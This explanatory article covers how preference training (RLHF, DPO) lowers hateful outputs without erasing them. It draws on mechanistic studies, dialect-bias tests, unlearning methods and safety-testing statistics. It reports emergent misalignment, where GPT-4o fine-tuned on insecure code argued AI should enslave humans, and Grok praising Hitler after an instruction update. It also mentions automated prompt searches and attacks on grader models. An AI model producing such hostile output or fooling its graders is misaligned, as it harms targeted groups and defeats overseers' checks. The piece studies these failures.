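Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out what a model would look like if RLHF met its objective perfectly. For a single prompt, that objective is the average, over the new model's answers, of the reward minus the penalty for change:

reward − β × log(p_new ÷ p_old)

The reward equals β × log(exp(reward ÷ β)), so the same expression can take this form:

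−β × log(p_new ÷ (p_old × exp(reward ÷ β)))

The product p_old × exp(reward ÷ β) is not yet a probability, because the products for all possible answers do not add up to 1. Dividing each one by their sum, Z, fixes this:

p_best = p_old × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

The objective is now:

β × log Z − β × (average of log(p_new ÷ p_best))

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the old probabilities and the rewards. The average on the right is the KL divergence between the new model and p_best. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the objective is highest when p_new equals p_best. Ideal training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results.

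Z cancels out in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

Suppose the old model gave a hateful answer to some prompt 1% of the time and a polite one 99% of the time. The table shows what happens when β is 1.

| Hateful answer's reward is lower by | Its relative odds shrink by a factor of | It appears about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 answers |
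| 2 | 7.4 | 730 answers |
| 5 | 148 | 14,700 answers |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2 million answers |

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so an answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. A rate of one in 2.2 million is very good for a single user, but over a billion prompts like this one, it would still mean about 460 hateful answers.

The old probability also depends on the prompt. If a user finds wording that would have made the old model give the hateful answer 99% of the time, the new model, with the same gap of 10, still gives it about once in 220 attempts. Training has reduced the odds by the same factor as before, but from a much higher starting point. This is one reason red teamers can keep finding failures in a model that does well on ordinary questions.

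### What the formula assumes

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states two of the conditions: the old model must give every answer some probability, and β must be above zero. Language models meet the first because the function that turns their internal scores into probabilities never produces an exact zero. Chatbots often ignore the least likely tokens when they write, which can in practice rule out an answer that depends on one very improbable slur, but does little against a hateful sentence made of ordinary words.

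The second condition is the developer's choice. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the ideal model produces only the answer with the highest reward, or a few answers that tie for it, so hateful text would disappear along with almost everything else.

The rewards must also be finite. Korbak and colleagues describe a hard ban as an alternative, which multiplies each text's old probability by 0 if the text contains a curse and by 1 if it doesn't. A word list can enforce a ban on curses, but a ban on hate would need a program that recognises every hateful text, and no filter can do that.

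Finally, the formula assumes that training reaches the ideal result. Real training adjusts parameters that all answers share, so it cannot set each answer's probability separately, and it stops after a limited time. The formula also does not cover fine-tuning on written answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to produce a model close to the original, while fine-tuning on examples can produce one arbitrarily far from it. The exact numbers in the table are therefore illustrative, but the general pattern, in which training shrinks probabilities without reducing them to zero, fits what researchers have found inside models.

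### What changes inside the model

Most of these researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues derived it by rearranging the formula above to express the reward in terms of the old and new probabilities. DPO has the same ideal result as RLHF.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2 Medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. The model has 24 layers, each with 4,096 units, usually called neurons. A neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's running calculation, and the more strongly the text activates the neuron, the more of the pattern it adds. Some patterns make particular words more likely.

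To find the neurons involved in abuse, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from the model's internal state, using more than 500,000 labelled online comments. They then picked the 128 neurons whose patterns most resembled the one the classifier used to detect toxicity. One made swear words more likely, and another did the same for words such as "idiots" and "stupid". Subtracting one of these patterns while the model wrote lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on a set of especially provocative prompts.

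The next step was to train GPT-2 with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2's ordinary continuation was marked as preferred over a deliberately toxic one. A program generated the pairs, so no annotator had to rank them. After training, the toxicity score fell to 0.208.

The toxic patterns were still there, almost unchanged. Training had changed every parameter slightly, and together these changes steered the calculation away from the states that activated the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues checked this explanation by making seven of those neurons easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original model's, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before.

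Yang, Sondej and colleagues dispute part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They applied DPO to four models. Then, in each original model, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting their activity to its post-DPO level. If quieter toxic neurons were the main cause of the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it.

| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | With only the toxic neurons changed |
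|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and as little as 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved away from toxicity and the others towards it, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks the harmful abilities. They agree with Lee and colleagues that the abilities survive but disagree about the mechanism.

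Other researchers have found a less scattered effect. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, swapped internal activity between a small Llama model and its retrained version, and traced the change in behaviour mainly to the middle layers. The training method may matter too. According to *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), DPO can make preferred and rejected answers harder to tell apart inside a model, while another method, KTO, preserves or increases the difference. A safety auditor could find a KTO-trained model easier to inspect than a DPO-trained one, even if both behaved equally well.

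The models in the table have at most about 8 billion parameters, and a single round of DPO is much simpler than the training behind a commercial chatbot. The results are good evidence that a model can stop producing abuse without losing the ability to produce it, but they do not establish how much of that ability remains in the largest chatbots.

### Prejudice that depends on dialect

Some prejudice remains because nobody penalises it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 models from five families, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to speakers of two dialects and judge their character.

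The researchers gave each model a text in African-American English or in standard American English and asked about the person who had said it. One version began "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers then compared how strongly each model associated the two versions with adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933.

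For three of the model families, the five adjectives most strongly associated with African-American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those adjectives were also among the top five that Americans chose for Black people in 1933 and 1951. Hofmann and colleagues used ratings of how favourable each adjective is and found that the models' associations were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans that the studies had recorded.

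When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, about African Americans by name, the strongest associations were all positive, although those with the dialect were all negative. Human feedback had widened the gap by improving what the models said openly about race while leaving their judgements based on dialect unchanged. Larger models did not solve the problem either.

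The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. When asked to match speakers to 84 occupations, the models were less likely to match speakers of African-American English with any job. The jobs they least associated with these speakers, such as professor, psychologist and economist, required a degree. In a hypothetical murder trial, the models chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African-American English. Texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing cannot adequately explain it.

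RLHF might miss this prejudice. Annotators can rank a racist statement lower, which makes the model less likely to produce it, but they have no reason to object when a chatbot recommends a job as a cook, because the prejudice shows only when someone compares the recommendations for many speakers. Under the RLHF formula, if a biased answer gets the same reward as a fair one, their relative odds stay where pretraining left them.

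The reward may also be biased. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African-American English and often scored them lower. It also reports that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove much of it.

Later tests confirm that the problem persisted after GPT-4, although their results differ in the details. *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of the limits of RLHF, found that every model it tested had negative associations with African Americans even when the prompt named the group. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. It used 2,019 tweets in African-American English, which crowdworkers had translated into standard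 English for an earlier project. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

The models rated the African-American English tweets more negatively, and the gap widened when they saw both versions side by side. That is worrying for hiring, where an employer might ask a model to rank candidates against one another. Some other Llama models showed the widening less consistently. Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues contrast this with the findings of Hofmann and colleagues, but Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, not a dialect. A model may have had far more training in how to talk about Black people than in how to talk about the way some of them speak.

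Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but not reliably in side-by-side comparisons. Neither study included the flagship models of late 2026, so how much bias remains in them is unknown.

### Hate without hateful words

A text can also be hateful without containing any word that a filter would catch. Researchers call this implicit hate. A typical example is a polite sentence claiming that some group is poor because it doesn't value education.

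Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested whether a method called DExperts works as well on implicit hate as on insults and swearing. The "experts" in the name are language models. One copy of GPT-2, the expert, has had extra training on non-toxic comments, and another, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. For each possible next token, the program computes:

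new probability ∝ original probability × (expert's probability ÷ anti-expert's probability)^1.5

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. If the expert gives an insult a probability of 1% and the anti-expert gives it 10%, the program multiplies the original probability by about 0.03. If both give a word the same probability, the word keeps its original weight. The method therefore works best against words that are themselves signs of abuse, and an abusive sentence made of neutral words can pass almost unchanged.

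Ordinary GPT-2 produced toxic continuations 4.2% of the time on openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and DExperts reduced this to zero. On ToxiGen, whose prompts are meant to draw out implicit hate about minority groups, 1.5% of continuations were toxic even with DExperts. Surana and colleagues attribute the difference to the anti-expert, which was trained mainly on explicit abuse.

The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The researchers did not run ordinary GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts, so they could not tell how much toxicity DExperts removed. They also relied on Perspective, which often misses implicit hate, so the true failure rate may be well above 1.5%. The program took 3.2 seconds per continuation on ToxiGen, compared with 2.0 seconds before. The ToxiGen continuations could be 30 tokens long and the others only 20, which would account for most of the extra time, but the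 researchers attribute it to difficult prompts requiring more work.

Newer models that companies have trained as assistants can do much worse. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, gave ToxiGen prompts to four of them, three from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Between 34% and 40% of the outputs scored above 0.5 on Perspective. These rates come from a stress test, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see such text.

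Zhang and colleagues then had each model flag and rewrite its own toxic sentences, and used the results for a round of DPO without human labelling. The share of toxic outputs fell to between 8% and 22%, but each model's worst output still scored above 0.90, only a few points lower than before. The extra training reduced the frequency of toxic outputs much more than the severity of the worst ones, as one would expect if training makes such outputs less probable without removing the model's ability to produce them. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the improvement could be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of implicit hate.

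### How hostile answers can return

Companies and their customers often train a finished model further, to teach it a new task or a house style. This can undo some of the earlier work, even when nobody intends it to.

The best-known case is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The training examples contained no hateful language, yet the model then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes arguing that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the request in each example gave a harmless reason for wanting flawed code, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something broader from the deception than how to write flawed code.

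OpenAI researchers followed this up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found internal activity associated with villainous characters in the pretraining text, and this activity grew stronger as the model turned hostile. This fits the idea that further training can reactivate something the model already contained. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour, so the damage was easy to repair once someone had noticed it. Both studies concern hostility in general and do not measure how much racism or misogyny comes back.

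*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) measured toxic language directly. Detoxifying GPT-2 Medium with DPO lowered its average toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.224. A short round of training on toxic text then raised the score to 0.357, undoing nearly half of the improvement. In Gemma 2B, a newer model from Google, the same training on toxic text undid about a quarter.

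Harmless text had almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium, but it raised the score of the DPO-trained Gemma from 0.244 to 0.304, exactly as much as the toxic text did. A customer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary documents could therefore accidentally weaken its training. A company can limit who retrains its model and test the result if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the parameters for anyone to download.

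### The case that training can remove more

Several lines of research suggest that the abuse does not have to stay in the model. A company can filter the pretraining data so there is less to suppress later. It can also try unlearning, or training a finished model to lose a specific ability or piece of knowledge.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues developed an unlearning method called REPO, which, like DPO, starts with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. REPO trains a small classifier to distinguish toxic from harmless text using the model's internal state at each token, while training the model to make the classifier fail. It also keeps the model's predictions for harmless text close to what they were. The model computes its next word from this internal state, so if the states for toxic and harmless text become the same, the predictions must too.

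The table compares REPO with DPO and two other unlearning methods. RMU pushes the model's internal states for toxic text in random directions, and circuit breakers try to cut the internal pathways that lead to toxic text. The scores are average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, first after detoxification and then after a short round of training on toxic text. Before detoxification, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B scored 0.486.

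| Method | GPT-2, detoxified | GPT-2, retrained | Gemma, detoxified | Gemma, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

REPO was only slightly better than DPO at first, but its effect was harder to undo. Retraining reversed 29% of its improvement in GPT-2 Medium and 15% in Gemma. REPO also withstood an automated search for prompts that bring toxic text back. The search raised the toxicity score of the DPO-trained GPT-2 to 0.660, well above the original model's, but left the REPO-trained one at 0.208. After REPO training, Gemma did as well as before on a general knowledge test.

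These results weaken the claim that training can only hide abuse. They don't show that REPO erased it, since GPT-2 Medium kept about 40% of its original toxicity score even before anyone attacked it. The other two unlearning methods did worse than DPO, and each left one model more toxic after retraining than it was originally. Both models were small, and neither had been trained as a chatbot.

Methods described as "unlearning" also do not always delete what the model learned. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes part of its method as permanently unlearning toxic representations. The method selects a few of the model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, and trains them so that toxicity depends on those heads as much as possible. This could make the abuse easier to suppress, but concentrating it in a few heads does not delete it. *Test-Time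 Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A program adjusts the numbers that represent the user's prompt until the answer scores below 0.5 for toxicity, so the protection lasts only as long as somebody keeps running the program.

Another reply to the critics is that a company shouldn't want to delete everything. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to describe the misconception, but should not present it as true half the time. Likewise, a chatbot must be able to recognize racist propaganda to help a moderator or a history teacher. Llama 3.1 could tell toxic sentences from harmless ones almost perfectly, but it also had the highest rate of toxic output of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

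Deep unlearning might damage that skill. REPO makes toxic and harmless text look alike inside the model, and a model that cannot distinguish them internally may be poor at recognizing either. The general knowledge test that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used would not detect such damage. A better test would have the model identify and explain hateful passages before and after unlearning.

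## Why every new version has to be tested again

Retraining a chatbot changes its parameters, so a clean safety record for one version is only indirect evidence about the next. The company has to test each new version, and the rarer hateful answers become, the more tests it needs to measure how rare they are.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a company runs n tests and sees no hateful answer. If each answer has the same probability p of being hateful, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% standard rules out any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies:

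(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the company can say only that the failure rate is probably below one in 333. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company needs three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total.

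These numbers matter because people use chatbots so much. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day. The table shows how many failures a day could still occur at that volume even if a test found none.

| Clean tests | Failure rate could still be | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 7.5 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 75,000 |
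| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2,500 |

The rule assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users type and that somebody recognises every failure. If people did the checking at 30 seconds per answer, reading three million answers from one version of one model would take 25,000 hours, or 12.5 working years, and would cost $312,500 at the rate OpenAI paid Sama.

### Forecasting failures from real conversations

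OpenAI has a cheaper way to estimate failures in ordinary use. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, then used an automatic labeller to look for violations. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be about 215,000 violations a day.

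The real number of hateful answers reaching users could be much lower. Harassment includes abuse that has nothing to do with race or religion, and the forecast covers what the model writes before other safeguards can block it. The sample also left out conversations that included images, as well as conversations from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

The labeller's mistakes matter more when failures are this rare. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would raise 10 false alarms per 100,000 answers, more than the estimated number of failures. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The forecast is more useful for comparing two versions, because the same labeller judges both and many of its mistakes should cancel out. By that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol would break the content rules about as often as GPT-5.5.

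To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had written. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more in the rarer categories. Errors of that size could easily hide a small deterioration. Even with a perfect simulation, a company would need about five million answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise from 8.6 per 100,000.

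### Tests that become too easy

The other approach is to use difficult prompts, where failures are common enough to count. Once nearly every model passes such a test, developers call it saturated, because it can no longer show whether a new version is better or worse than the last.

OpenAI replaced its saturated content tests with Production Benchmarks, which use conversations based on difficult examples from real traffic, particularly cases that its existing models had handled badly. A score of 1.000 means that no answer broke the company's policy. The table gives the hate scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, published in May 2026, and *GPT-5.6*, an update published in August 2026.

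| Model | Score published in May | Score published in August |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | Not yet released | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Not yet released | 0.982 |

GPT-5.5 Instant's score rose from 0.827 to 1.000 between the two publications, a bigger change than any in the August column. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test data change over time, and that it retests the latest versions of older models. It advises against comparing scores from different cards. The August column alone therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI solved the problem in the spring and then let it return, and even the two perfect scores are provisional.

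The August differences are also tiny. All the scores in that column fit a test of 57 cases, where one failure gives a score of 0.982 and two give 0.965. If the test was that size, the June update failed two cases and GPT-5.6 Sol failed one. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between them. By the rule of three, even if a model passed all 57 cases, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 5%.

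A difference between two versions can fail to reach statistical significance because nothing has changed or because the test is too small to detect the change. In May, GPT-5.5 Instant scored nearly eight points lower on hate than GPT-5.3 Instant, and OpenAI called the two comparable. It used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one version passed and the other failed. The two scores fit a test with 52 cases, in which the older model failed five and the newer one nine. If the newer model failed the same five plus four more, only those four would count. With two equally good versions, all four would favor the same one by chance one time in eight, which is too often to meet the usual standard of one in twenty. GPT-5.5 Instant may well have been worse at avoiding hate, but the test could not establish it.

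A test built from old failures can also make a new version look safer than it is. A chatbot picks its words partly by chance, so some of the old failures were partly bad luck, and a new version would probably pass a few of those cases without being any safer. It might also fail on prompts that earlier versions handled well. Those prompts would not be in the test, so red teamers still have to look for them.

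### When one AI model grades another

Automatic graders, usually language models working from a written policy, make it practical to repeat these tests for every release. But if the grader changes, the scores can change even when the chatbot hasn't.

Keeping an old grader avoids this problem but preserves its blind spots. In May 2026, OpenAI was still using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to grade a test of gender stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts. In each conversation, the user first gives a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley, and GPT-4o then rates any harmful difference between the answers. OpenAI says GPT-4o's ratings have been consistent with human ones. That supports using it for this task but does not show that it would notice a coded insult in another language. In Cohere's multilingual study, native speakers found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did.

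Attackers can also fool the grader. When a model has to withstand every one of many automated attacks, a single mistaken verdict can turn a pass into a failure. OpenAI notes that both the model and the grader have to withstand many attempts, and calls the results "directional rather than definitive".

Test results can also differ from what happens in use. In an August test that used a language model to play the user in long conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the version of ChatGPT it was replacing. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm. Tests for hateful output could likewise overstate or understate the problem, so OpenAI continues to monitor its content categories after a launch.

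### The releases keep coming

By September 2026, OpenAI had a new model to test, GPT-6 Astra. The company reported that it did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its content tests and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI also reran attacks that had worked in earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses had not returned, which software engineers call regression testing. This is cheap because the attacks already exist, but it only checks for known weaknesses.

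The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed later that month, with their own test results. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects the company's system cards, has since listed two documents about October updates to GPT-6 Luna. A model's name does not reliably identify the version somebody tested. When OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT in August, it kept the July version in its coding tool, Codex.

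Anthropic's schedule is similar. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well as earlier models on prompts related to its usage policy, and tended to raise concerns earlier in a conversation when a request was suspicious. The policy covers much more than hate, so this is only a general indication of how the model handles hateful content. Anthropic released a system card for Claude Opus 5 in July and one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

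### The Anti-Defamation League's index

Companies choose their own tests, so outside checks are valuable even when they arrive late. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) announced the results of one of the largest in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). It held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025 to see how they respond to ordinary users, not determined attackers. Human and AI evaluators judged the answers.

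| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported these scores. A model scored higher if it refused an antisemitic request and explained why, and lower if it did as the user asked, so the scores are not percentages of answers free from hate. This helps explain how ChatGPT could score 57 here when OpenAI's own scores for hate are usually above 0.8. OpenAI checks whether an answer contains anything its policy forbids. A neutral summary of an antisemitic pamphlet might pass that check, but ADL would mark it down for offering no rebuttal.

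The models did worst on summaries. When asked to summarise a document, some set out arguments for the claim that Jews control the financial system without indicating that it was harmful or false. The models did best on survey questions, which ask directly what the model thinks of a statement. According to Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism*, even Grok, which came last overall, often detected bias in that format. A company that tested only with direct questions would overestimate how well its model handles hateful content.

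ADL divided its prompts into "anti-Jewish", "anti-Zionist" and "extremist" categories. The first includes Holocaust denial and old myths about Jewish control of the media, which few would dispute that a chatbot should reject. The second covers what ADL defines as antisemitism aimed at Zionists or Zionism, but critics argue that ADL treats some political opposition to Israel as hatred of Jews. *Study Finds Large Language Models Struggle with Detecting and Countering Antisemitic Content* (2026) mentions criticism of ADL's definitions. The overall score combines both categories, so someone who rejects ADL's view of Zionism cannot tell from that score alone how well a model handles the rest.

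Each model in the index had 4,181 chats spread over 37 topics, or only about 113 per topic. Even if every answer on a topic had been good, the model's true failure rate on that topic could still be as high as 2.7%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

The index's results were three months old when ADL published it in January 2026. The Claude model it tested was Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced. ADL warned that the same tests might give different results on newer models. The index is therefore better evidence of large differences between companies in late 2025 than of which chatbot someone should use now.

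### How an update undid Grok's training

Earlier safety work can fail quickly. In July 2025, a few weeks before ADL began its tests, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and advocated a second Holocaust, according to The Forward, a Jewish newspaper.

xAI blamed an update to the software that connects Grok to X, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. According to the company, the update was live for 16 hours and reactivated old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. If a user wrote something extremist, Grok was therefore inclined to reply in the same spirit. xAI said it had removed the old code.

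Outsiders could not check the whole explanation, but it is plausible because Grok could still write such answers after its safety training. The update changed the instructions, so the old test results no longer applied to the product people were using.

A test of the language model alone would not have caught the fault. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, because the model should behave well even if those safeguards fail. But a company also has to test the complete product, with the same instructions and surrounding text the model will receive in use, and repeat the test whenever somebody edits that text or those instructions. Editing a few lines of instructions can take minutes and might not look like making a new version.

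### New words and more languages

A chatbot can also become outdated without being changed, because people invent new ways to express hatred. In the mid-2010s, antisemites on social media began putting triple parentheses around names to mark people as Jewish. A filter trained on older text would have treated the parentheses as nothing more than odd punctuation. Once moderators learn what a code means, its users have a reason to switch to another, so somebody has to follow these communities and add new examples to the tests. For tasks like this, an extremism researcher is worth paying more than a general annotator.

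News events also create new prompts. During the Iran war in March 2026, ADL asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about antisemitism and the war. The researchers used eight prompts, each in English and Persian, and collected 800 answers in three weeks, according to JNS's *AI chatbots struggle to identify Jew-hatred in Persian, ADL finds*. ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reports that all four chatbots did worse in Persian.

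In one example, ADL's *Lost in Translation* asked a chatbot whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". The chatbot identified the word as an antisemitic slur when asked in English, but when asked in Persian it discussed geopolitical strategy and national interests and rarely mentioned antisemitism.

Eight prompts are too few to measure how much worse the chatbots perform in Persian overall, and ADL chose a subject on which it expected problems to matter. The finding is still a good reason to test each language separately. To show a failure rate below one in a million in each of eight languages, a company would need 24 million tests without a failure. Translating the English prompts would save some effort but miss local insults like the one in Cohere's Filipino prompt.

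### Images and voice

A picture can turn a harmless sentence into a hateful one. "Look how many of them there are" is an ordinary remark under a photograph of pigeons and an insult under a photograph of worshippers leaving a mosque. A test therefore has to include combinations of words and pictures, which far outnumber the words or pictures alone.

OpenAI tests its models on forbidden requests that combine text and images. In the August results, the hate scores on this test fell gradually from one version to the next.

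| Model | Score for hate with images |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.998 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.997 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.994 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.986 |

OpenAI found no significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant, but the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 1.4% over the five versions. This rise could still be chance. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had also done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hate with images, though again not significantly. A company that compares each version only with the last one can miss a slow decline, because no single step is large enough to count as significant. A comparison with a version from a year earlier would be more likely to reveal a trend.

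Voice also makes testing harder, because a chatbot that speaks can mock someone's accent while reading out a polite sentence. A grader working only from a transcript would pass the answer, so a person or a model that can process sound has to check the recording. Listening takes longer than reading, since ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute.

### When the company changes its rules

A company might change what it forbids even if the model, the language and the medium all stayed the same. In 2026 OpenAI merged its separate tests for hate and harassment because they overlapped, and it still calls the combined test "hate". A "hate" score from before the merger therefore measures something different from one after it.

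OpenAI has also changed what counts as a pass. In its earlier 2026 cards, it measured whether an answer contained forbidden material. For GPT-6 Astra, it measured whether both the answer and the model's actions were acceptable, since the model can now do things such as send messages on a user's behalf. A test of the reply alone would miss an agent that answered its user politely but posted an abusive message elsewhere.

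Developers also add tests when they write new rules for particular users. In August, OpenAI published its first separate test results for users under 18. The six categories include eating disorders, gore and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but not hate, so they cannot show whether teenagers are more or less likely than adults to receive a hateful answer.

Whenever a rule changes, someone has to review the old test cases and decide which expected answers are now wrong. On a test with 57 cases, a revised rule that turned one pass into a failure would lower the score by 1.8 points, the same as the gap between the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant.
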